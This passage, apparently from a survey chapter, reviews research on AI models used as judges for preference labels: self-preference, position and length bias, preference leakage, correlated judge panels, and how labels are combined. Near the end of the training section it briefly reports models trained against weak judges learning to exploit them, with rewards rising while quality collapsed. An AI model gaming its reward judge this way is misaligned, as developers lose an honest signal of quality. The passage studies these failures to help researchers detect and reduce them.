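| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

The differences are calculated from unrounded scores. Sharing a family with the judge added an average of 6.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 8.4).

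A more obvious measure, the gap between a judge's scores for its own model family and its scores for the others, mixes bias with answer quality. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so by this measure the Qwen judge looks heavily biased, at 16 points, and the Yi judge doesn't look biased at all.

Familiarity may explain part of the effect. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per word fragment, as text from other families. When the researchers accounted for predictability, their estimate of the family effect shrank by 61%. They caution that this doesn't prove a causal link, since whatever makes an answer predictable to a judge might also lead the judge to rate it highly. Controlling for quality with blind human verdicts left the effect unchanged.

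The judges were also very sensitive to order. They picked a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Random inconsistency cannot explain a rate that high, since a judge choosing at random would reverse its verdict only half the time. Each reversal counts as a tie, which also hides any family preference on that pair. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the family effect was 21.1 points, although those pairs may not be typical.

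To see how much this affects decisions, Awuni and colleagues used a panel of all four judges as the reference. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the reference. Family bias accounts for only part of this difference, because removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using a Qwen judge alone changed 22.1% of outcomes, and using a Gemma judge alone changed 58.3%, much of it because Gemma often chose whichever answer came first.

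They recommend five checks:

1. Measure family preference by comparing different judges on the same family's answers.
2. Don't let a family whose answers are being compared dominate the panel.
3. Show each pair in both orders and report how often the verdict reverses.
4. Record how predictable each judge finds each answer.
5. Report how the outcomes change when the panel changes.

A developer who plans to use one judge can still run these checks by having a few other judges label a sample of pairs, then using only the one judge after that. The study used models from 2024 in an evaluation, so the effect may be larger or smaller for current judges.

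### Preference leakage

A judge's preferences can also influence the answers indirectly. If a developer fine-tunes a small model on answers written by GPT-4o, the small model picks up some of GPT-4o's style. If GPT-4o then judges the small model's answers, it may reward that style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) names this problem and defines it as an inflated score caused by a relationship between the judge and the model that generated the training data.

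The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. They then compared the resulting students in pairs, with each student's teacher as a judge. If a student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average is 50%. Its leakage score is 20%, because 60% is a fifth higher than that average. The researchers then average the two students' scores.

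With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage depends on which models are involved. The effect weakened as the relationship between judge and generator became more distant:

| Relationship between judge and data generator | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
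| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on subjective ones, such as writing. It is also hard to notice. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, although a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the GPT-4o and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for much of the leakage.

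### Style and length

A judge may favour certain formatting, whoever wrote the answer. Soumik measured this with 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold text. The score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, averaged over both orders of presentation. A second test compared short answers with versions padded with filler to almost three times the length, and scored preference for the longer version in the same way.

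| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two human annotators chose markdown in 57% of verdicts on 30 of the pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97%. Two people are too few to establish what readers want, but the gap is wide.

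Judges probably favour formatting and length because these features often accompany real merits. Headings and lists make technical answers easier to follow, and a longer answer may cover more. All five judges did detect completeness, preferring a full answer to a truncated one at least 88% of the time. But a judge can also reward formatting or length when the answer is no better for it. For the grieving user, a judge that favours length might choose reply B because it is longer rather than because she would find the advice useful.

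The preference for markdown was much weaker in creative writing, where it ranged from +0.40 for Gemini Flash to −0.45 for GPT-4o. In mathematics, Gemini Pro and Claude chose markdown every time. Soumik ran these tests in spring 2025 with ten questions per topic, so developers need to test their own judge on their own kind of task.

### One set of priorities everywhere

A judge with none of these biases must still decide how much weight to give warmth against usefulness, or frankness against tact. Suppose 60% of users would prefer a reply like A to one like B. If a different person labels each of 1,000 similar pairs, about 600 labels will favour A, and a reward model can learn the split. A single AI judge with a slight preference for A may choose it all 1,000 times. The labels would then contain no trace of the minority's preference, even though both methods collect one label per pair.

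Developers set some of these priorities openly. In their rubric, Wei and colleagues gave creativity 30% of the total score and cultural appropriateness 15%. People from one culture may reasonably set those weights for greetings in their own language, but they could suit other users badly.

Other priorities come from the judge itself. Zhang and colleagues found that when people were split between complying with a request and refusing it, their AI judge usually favored complying. A developer who trained a model on that judge's labels would pass on the same tendency, perhaps without noticing. Wei and colleagues warn that training on AI feedback could amplify cultural biases in a judge's principles and lead to stereotyped writing, but they did not measure this.

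### Improving a judge without adding others

Better instructions reduce some of these faults. Soumik compared nine ways of running the five judges in the table above. The method that did best on everyday questions asked the judge to reason step by step and score five criteria, repeated this with the answers in the opposite order, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts differed. The table compares this combined method with a minimal prompt. The everyday questions come from MT-Bench, which has human labels, and the trick questions come from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

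| Judge | Everyday, minimal prompt | Everyday, combined method | Trick, minimal prompt | Trick, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

On the everyday questions, Gemini Flash with the combined method agreed with people more often than any other judge did, and it cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude with the same method cost about 15 times as much. So a cheap judge with good instructions can match a more expensive one.

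Three of the judges did worse on the trick questions with this method. Recording a tie whenever a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers is sensible if the answers are close, and 24% of the human labels on the everyday questions were ties. But it discards correct verdicts when one answer is plainly better. Step-by-step reasoning alone was safer because it did not lower any judge's agreement on either set of questions.

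Reducing one bias can also increase another. Step-by-step reasoning cut Claude's preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 but raised GPT-4o's preference for padded answers from −0.04 to +0.26. No method reduced the preference for length across all the judges.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues asked judges to pick a winner on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and let the majority of the five decide. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% across four strongly biased models. The reduction was 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the average for the other three was much lower. Asking judges for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

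Another approach is to measure the bias on a separate set of examples and adjust the judge's scores accordingly. In a test by Li and colleagues on pairs with human labels, this adjustment reduced GPT-4's tendency to err in favour of its students from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Prompting the judge or paraphrasing the answers did not help.

### Why a small bias matters more in training

A judge's small bias changes the result of an evaluation only when the contest is close, but a model trained on that judge's labels can keep changing until it fully exploits the bias.

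Suppose a judge chooses the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. With 100 such pairs, chance could easily produce or hide this preference, because the standard error is about 5 percentage points. With 100,000 pairs, the standard error is less than 0.2 points. Collecting more labels from the same judge therefore averages out most of its random mistakes but doesn't reduce its preference for length, which the reward model can then learn precisely.

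Training then magnifies this preference. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. The formula behind DPO multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A model that began by writing the long and short versions equally often would end up writing the long one 88% of the time. Real training may stop before that point, but it pushes in the same direction on every prompt where the answers vary in length.

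The best way to test whether a judge's preferences pass to the model is to train the same model under different judges, but few researchers have done this. Li and colleagues trained copies of Mistral-7B with DPO, using preference labels from either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5. Each judge then favoured the copy trained on its own labels. The leakage score, which measures this bias, was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when copies were trained to imitate the judge's answers. The effect was smaller, but it suggests that labels alone can pass on a judge's preferences.

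*QUBRIC* (2026) compared three judges while keeping the prompts, scoring criteria and starting model fixed. The trained models were similar in quality, but the Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and the model trained with it hit the length limit more often.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Judging the Judges*, found larger differences. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, separately with each of five judges that used identical criteria. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 before training. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models was about as large as the lowest-scoring model's gain from training. Accuracy also varied, from 34.5% to 40.6%, on a set of difficult science questions with known answers, so the effect did not depend on an AI judge scoring the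 test.

A high score from the training judge does not guarantee quality, because the model may have learned to exploit the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that when models were trained with small judges that did not reason before scoring, their rewards kept rising while their scores from a stronger judge collapsed.

Longer answers were the most visible side effect in the experiment by Liu, Harrington and colleagues. Before training, about 4% of the model's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, 16% did under Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 76% under DeepSeek-V3.1 and 97% under gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers could correct this without adding a judge. Training under GPT-4o mini with a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815 and raised the HealthBench score from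 0.296 to 0.314.

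## Choosing judges and measuring their independence

Unlike a length penalty, which corrects a bias the developer has already noticed, adding judges can reduce the effect of mistakes nobody has noticed, provided the judges make different ones. A developer choosing a panel therefore needs to know how good each judge is and how much its verdicts add to those of the others.

### Why a panel can beat its members

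The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose several judges choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If each judge is right more than half the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows.

The table shows how often the majority is right when both conditions hold, and when one of them fails.

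| Judges | Each right 70% of the time, independent | Each right 40% of the time, independent | Each right 70% of the time, half of verdicts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 35.2% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 31.7% | 76.8% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 26.7% | 80.1% |

Judges who are usually wrong do worse as a group than alone. In the last column, the judges vote independently on half of the items and all give the same verdict on the other half, perhaps because a confident tone sways them. Voting still helps, but the majority can't be right more than 85% of the time, however many judges are added.

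The theorem doesn't apply when the panel serves as an opinion poll, as with the two replies to the grieving user. Independence still matters, because polling five judges with the same training is a bit like interviewing five people from one household.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that, on six datasets, the combined votes of a panel of smaller AI models from different families did better than a single large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, describes the baseline in that study as the average individual judge rather than a single large one. Either way, the result doesn't show whether a panel beats its own best member, which a developer who already has a good judge needs to know.

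### Effective votes

Effective votes are the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the actual panel. Suppose the errors of each of $k$ judges have variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

For $n$ independent judges, it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the formula, which the statistician Leslie Kish used for surveys:

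$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

With no correlation, $k$ judges are worth $k$ votes. With perfect correlation, they are worth one. Five judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.5 are worth

$$\frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} = 1.67 \text{ votes}$$

A hundred such judges would be equivalent to 1.98 independent votes, and no number of them could exceed 2, because the formula's upper limit is $1/\bar\rho$. The panel in the last column of the table above has exactly this correlation, $\bar\rho = 0.5$.

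To measure the correlation between judges' errors, a developer needs reference labels for a sample of items. The developer scores each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlates the scores of different judges. The rate at which judges agree doesn't measure this correlation, because two accurate judges often agree just by both being right.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

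Kohli measured this for nine AI judges from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Most of the items came from ChaosNLI, a collection of language-inference questions, each answered by 100 people. In two of its three parts, MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more likely explanation of what happened between two events. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each part and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the human majority.

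On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% confidence interval, 2.07 to 2.31). Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would have been if judges with the same individual error patterns had voted independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best judge alone | Simulated independent panel |
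|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It beat its average member there by about 4.5 points. A panel therefore helps a developer who can't tell which judge is best, but identifying the best judge may help more than adding judges.

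RewardBench is closer to preference labelling, because judges choose the better of two answers in chat, safety and reasoning. The nine judges were equivalent to even fewer independent votes on this benchmark. But its pairs have definite reference labels, so it doesn't test matters of taste either.

Unanimous verdicts were wrong much more often than they would be if the judges voted independently. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. Every judge was wrong on 51 items, although independent judges would hardly ever all be wrong on even one. In many of these mistakes, the judges chose "contradiction" when most people didn't.

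Choosing judges from different developers did very little to make them more independent. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.93 independent votes. So excluding judges from a candidate's own family, which guards against family preference, doesn't make the remaining judges independent.

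Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the judges' answers made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli tried to close the gap between the actual panel and the simulated independent one by counting votes differently. Weighting each judge by its accuracy, or statistically estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes alone, closed at most 11% of the gap. A third method, which also used the correlations between judges, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI, so Kohli excluded it from the headline figure as unstable. The simulated panel is a demanding standard that real judges may never reach.

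People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten human annotators would be worth 5.79 independent votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing labels at random from the 100 answers to each item, so the estimates leave out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

A bigger difficulty is how to define an error on contested items. If 45 people out of 100 chose one label and 40 chose another, a judge who picked the second counts as wrong. When several judges do this, they appear to share an error, but they may share a defensible reading. Kohli deliberately sampled many items on which people disagreed. However, even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes, so contested items explain only a little of the correlation.

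### How many people a panel is worth

A developer who wants the full distribution of views needs to know how well a panel reproduces the split in people's labels, not how often its majority label matches theirs. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) show that the number of humans a panel is worth depends on which of these is measured. Their 32 judges came from ten developers and included much newer models than Kohli's, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The study used 1,000 items from each of the same three language-inference datasets.

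They compared the panel's vote shares on each item with the shares among 100 people, and averaged the squared difference. They then asked how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate. If a fraction $h_\ell$ of people choose label $\ell$, the expected squared error of a sample of $m$ people is

$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(1 - \sum_\ell h_\ell^2\Big)$$

Suppose users split 60 to 40 on many pairs like the two replies to the grieving user, and every AI judge picks the majority's favourite each time. The panel's votes split 100 to 0, so its squared error is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. For one randomly chosen person, the expected error is $1 - 0.6^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.48$. The panel is therefore equivalent to $0.48/0.32 = 1.5$ people, however many judges it has, even though its majority matches the users' majority on every pair.

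Li and colleagues also measured variety as the number of random people who would differ from the human average in as many distinct ways as the AI judges did. The table gives both measures alongside ordinary effective votes. Its last row comes from a separate test where a different set of 32 AI judges decided whether online comments were toxic.

| Dataset | Effective votes | People needed to match its accuracy on the split | People needed to match its variety |
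|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 1.97 | 2.30 | 4.24 |
| SNLI | 2.23 | 3.75 | 6.46 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.00 | 3.44 | 6.50 |
| Civil Comments (toxicity) | 1.68 | 1.49 | 2.84 |

Variety gives the most favourable result because judges can differ from people in many directions and still, on average, be far from the human split. A developer who wants to reproduce users' views should use the middle measure. On that measure, adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. The researchers estimate that an unlimited number would be worth 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 people on the three language-inference datasets, only slightly more than their 32 judges were worth.

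The toxicity test is the most relevant to values, and it gave the lowest figures. At least 50 people had rated each comment, and the 32 judges together reproduced the split in those ratings about as well as one or two random people would. The researchers sampled equally from comments that few, some and most people found toxic, so contested comments were probably more common than in ordinary use. The test also used different judges from the other rows, so its figures are not strictly comparable with theirs.

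### Choosing judges that add something

Li and colleagues evaluated every possible panel of five and of seven judges, more than 3.5 million combinations for each dataset. On all four datasets and at both sizes, at least one panel was both more accurate and more varied than the panel formed by picking the most accurate individual judges.

A developer could find a better panel by replacing at most two judges. These swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and variety by 25% to 56%. The removed judges ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between fifteenth and last. The improvement came from removing accurate judges that duplicated one another.

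On MNLI, for example, the five most accurate judges reproduced the human split as well as 2.13 random people. After the swaps, the five-judge panel did as well as 2.55 people, which was better than all 32 judges together. But the researchers chose the panels and tested them on the same items, so some of the gain may be luck. The smallest gain in accuracy, 0.1 points, is one item in a thousand.

*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) sorts judges into three roles that depend on which judges are already on the panel. A copy adds nothing to the existing judges' verdicts, and a complement improves predictions in general. A specialist improves predictions only on one kind of item, such as unsafe requests, so it is worth calling only on those items.

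Their method begins with an empty panel and a set of items with reference labels. It works as follows:

1. On part of the set, estimate the reference label that usually goes with each combination of verdicts.
2. On another part, measure how much each unused judge would reduce the squared error of those estimates, minus a charge for its cost.
3. Add the judge with the largest improvement, and repeat until no improvement exceeds a chosen threshold.
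4. Repeat the search within each kind of item to find specialists.

The developer must be able to recognise the kind of item before calling a specialist. A human label may help to analyse the results, but it isn't available when a new item arrives.

The table shows accuracy on held-out items, averaged over ten random divisions of the data.

| Test | Best single judge | All judges | Selected judges | Judges called per item |
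|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (trick questions) | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 of 7 |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 83.5% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 2.3 of 7 |
| RewardBench (preferences) | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.8 of 7 |
| Arena100K (preferences) | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1 of 7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.7% | 93.1% | 92.0% | 1.7 of 5 |

Selection helped most on LLMBar, where different judges handled different kinds of trick well. On Arena100K, a set of broad preference comparisons, the method stopped after one judge because none of the others added enough. A panel may therefore not help with everyday preferences, although most of these judges were small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

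Zhu and colleagues also added four exact copies of one judge to the pool. Their method ignored the copies. A method that weighted judges by estimated reliability gave the duplicated votes too much influence, and its squared error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286. Real judges are rarely exact copies, but correlated ones can distort a vote in the same way.

The selective method saved calls, but in nine of ten comparisons its squared error was higher, often only slightly, than that of the best method that called every judge. The choice of specialists was also unstable. Even the specialists that the researchers picked out as representative appeared in only five or six of the ten random divisions, so a developer would need more labelled items before relying on them.

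### How selection can remove a minority view

These methods reward judges for matching reference labels. If the reference is the average or majority label from several people, a judge that shares the minority's standard looks inaccurate, and the developer may drop it.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 AI judges scored the same 15 Thai bar examination essays from 0 to 10, using the official marking rules and a model answer. In three of the essays, the candidate had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules don't specify how to mark such an answer. Examiner A treated the reasoning as unusable, while B and C considered it good.

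| Essay | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Average | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.0 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

None of the 26 AI judges consistently gave scores as low as A's. On these essays, 22 judges averaged in or near B and C's range, three averaged between that range and A's scores, and only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, with an average of 2.33. The judges came from many developers and ranged widely in size and price, so a more varied selection of current models might still not have included one that consistently scored as low as A.

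Selecting the judges closest to the examiners' average would make the omission harder to correct. On these essays, an AI judge that reproduced A's scores exactly would be 3.7 points from the average, and one that reproduced B's would be 1.6 points away. Gemini was only 0.8 points away. This test would therefore reject a perfect copy of A and prefer Gemini to a perfect copy of B, since an average of two opposing standards can favour a judge who holds neither.

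High agreement among AI judges can hide a human reading that they have all missed. Over all 15 essays, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for the three AI judges in the table and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three contested essays, the figures were 0.79 and 0.73. The AI judges looked more consistent than the examiners almost entirely because of those three essays, on which they had missed one of the human readings.

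The evidence is thin, with only one dissenting examiner and three essays on the same question. Many of the AI scores also lay between the two human positions, so it is a little too strong to claim that the AI judges adopted the majority's reading. The researchers didn't test judge selection directly. The filtering follows from the arithmetic, which holds for any reference that averages opposing views. A developer can avoid this filtering by comparing each candidate judge with each examiner separately and keeping at least one judge that matches each standard worth representing.

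### Recruiting human judges

If AI judges don't hold a view that some users hold, the developer may have to ask people, which costs far more. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had AI models and crowd workers label posts about the 2024 US election under five headings, including hate speech and satire. They put the cost of labelling 1,000 posts at about $130 with one crowd worker per post. With three per post, the number they used, it would cost about $390. The six AI models cost between $0.05 and $8.97 each, or less than $12 in total.

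Adding AI judges was cheap but soon stopped helping. A vote of three models generally matched the human majority better than single models did, but a vote of five did slightly worse than a vote of three.

The researchers also had to screen their workers, because at first some marked every label true or every label false. They then accepted only US workers with a special qualification from the recruitment platform, more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. This stopped the careless answers, but the panel wasn't representative. Of the 34 workers, 24 were men, 14 were Democrats and only three were Republicans.

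Workers who were politically further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech and slightly less likely to call it speculation, but the correlations were weak (about 0.14 and −0.07). There were also so few conservatives that a political pattern is hard to separate from the habits of a few individuals.

Larger samples suggest that demographic balance alone won't supply the missing standards. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three AI models with human annotators on four sets of labels for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. At most, a model was about 5% more likely to agree with one gender, racial or educational group than with another. How much the annotators disagreed with each other was a much better predictor of whether a model agreed with any one of them.

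The favoured group varied between datasets, but the three models mostly favoured the same group within each dataset, so adding another model would not have corrected the imbalance. The small differences between groups also don't mean that the models covered everyone's views, because two people of the same age, sex and education may disagree about whether a grieving person wants advice. A developer who wants both views on the panel can give recruits a few test pairs and select for different answers as well as different backgrounds.

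### When people review AI labels

People asked to check an AI judge's labels can lose the independence that made them worth hiring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 crowd workers. The main task was to decide which of 20 themes applied to quotations from community discussions about Covid vaccines. Some workers saw labels suggested by an AI model, and others did not. Five people labelled each quotation.

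| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also gave | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also gave | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average time per quotation | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The ranges cover three ways of showing the suggestions. Agreement among all five people was highest when the suggested labels were already highlighted. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the effect. The suggestions saved no time, although workers who saw them had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were.

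The suggestions changed the content of the labels as well as the level of agreement. The majority found the theme of basing decisions on data in 4 quotations without suggestions and in 19 with them. Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident, so asking people how sure they were would not have exposed the problem.

If a developer tests an AI judge against labels from people who saw that judge's suggestions, the judge will look much better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues measured GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines how many of the correct labels a model finds with how many of its labels are correct. It was 0.47 against independent human labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The study used crowd workers and a difficult set of themes, and experts may resist suggestions better. Still, the safest procedure is to collect people's verdicts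 before showing them any AI label.

### A large mixed pipeline

People can also label a small set of preference pairs, which AI judges then use as a guide for labelling the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million to train a family of reward models.

In the first stage, people labelled a set of pairs under a detailed protocol. A group of AI judges then labelled similar pairs, with some of the human-labelled examples in their prompts. The researchers asked each AI judge several times, combined its answers, then combined the results across judges. They trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human labels, and looked for more pairs like the ones the model got wrong. After eight rounds, they had about a million pairs.

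The second stage used no new human labels. The AI judges reviewed the remaining public pairs for which the first-stage reward model's choice differed from the existing label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, also helped decide which pairs to keep.

The researchers tested the parts of this process separately during the first round. Filtering extra data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the AI judges similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than AI filtering alone. A modest number of human labels therefore made the AI panel more useful, though still less effective than people.

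Annotators' instructions and tools also mattered. Their labels improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer would need, and by 3.2 points under the full protocol, which also allowed search engines and AI assistants.

Checking facts and running code should make labels more accurate. But the AI-written notes may also have pulled annotators towards a common standard, as the suggestions did in the vaccine study, and the benchmark scores can't separate the two effects. The consistency checks in the second stage carry a similar risk for contested pairs. If someone in a public dataset preferred reply B, but the reward models and AI judges all rate reply A higher, the pipeline will treat that person's preference as an error. Liu and colleagues also added the rejected pairs, with their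 labels reversed, to the training data for an experimental version of their best model, and its average benchmark score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

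## Combining labels without human reference labels

A developer who has many AI verdicts but no human labels to check them against must still combine each set of verdicts into one training target. The simplest rules treat all judges alike. More complex rules estimate which judges to trust from patterns of agreement between them across many items, but require stronger assumptions about why judges agree.

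### Votes and averages

No rule beats majority vote if one answer is correct and the judges are equally accurate, right more than half the time, and independent in their mistakes. But majority vote counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. The mean score takes strength into account, provided a point means the same to every judge.

Suppose the five judges each give the two replies to the grieving user a score out of ten. Judges 1 to 3 give most answers similar scores, while judges 4 and 5 use the whole scale. The typical spread below is the standard deviation of a judge's scores.

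| Judges | Score for A | Score for B | Typical spread | Lead, in spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 8 | 7 | 0.5 | A by 2 |
| 4 and 5 (each) | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | B by 2 |

On raw scores, B wins 7.8 to 6.4. The usual way to put judges' scores on one scale is to subtract each judge's average score and divide by that judge's spread. All five leads are then the same size, so A wins.

This correction makes sense if judges 4 and 5 merely use more of the scale. If they detect larger differences between answers, the correction discards that information. It also magnifies the noise of a judge that barely distinguishes between answers.

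In practice, taking the strength of judges' preferences into account often helps. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean score with majority vote on six sets of human labels, using panels of small AI models as judges. The mean score was more accurate on five sets, by 0.8 to 8.3 percentage points, and almost equal on the sixth.

### Using a judge's probabilities

An AI judge gives a probability to every possible score before it writes one down. Developers usually keep only the most likely score, but they can average all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example in which a judge's most likely score is 5 out of 5 for both of two stories. The weighted averages are 3.84 for the first story and 3.31 for the second, so the judge leans towards the first.

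In tests of four judges on two benchmarks with human labels, the average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without first writing an explanation, using the average raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.2% to 79.3%. Most of the gain came from breaking ties. Llama's most likely scores were tied on 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the average picked the better answer 69% of the time.

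Asking judges to reason before scoring made their probabilities cluster around one score. With averaged scores, judges did better without this reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore help judges that report only a verdict but hurt those whose probabilities the developer can read.

Using probabilities instead of votes seems to help less with panels. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) combined nine small judges on about 34,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two answers. Averaging the judges' probabilities matched the users' choices 63.2% of the time, and majority vote 63.9%. When the judges saw each pair in both orders, averaging did slightly better, at 66.8% against 66.3%. Nine votes for A or B can't tie, which may be why the probabilities added so little.

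A judge's probability of 0.6 for A reflects the judge's uncertainty, which may be quite different from the share of users who prefer A.

### Dawid-Skene: estimating accuracy from the votes

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each judge's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. To see why error rates matter, suppose that one of the two replies really is better. Judges 1 to 3, who chose A, are right 60% of the time, and judges 4 and 5, who chose B, are right 90% of the time. If they err independently and neither reply is favoured beforehand, the odds for B are

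$$\frac{(0.9/0.1)^2}{(0.6/0.4)^3} = \frac{81}{3.375} = 24$$

So B has a 96% chance of being better, although it lost the vote. Each judge's vote has a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right, so one judge with 90% accuracy outweighs five with 60% accuracy.
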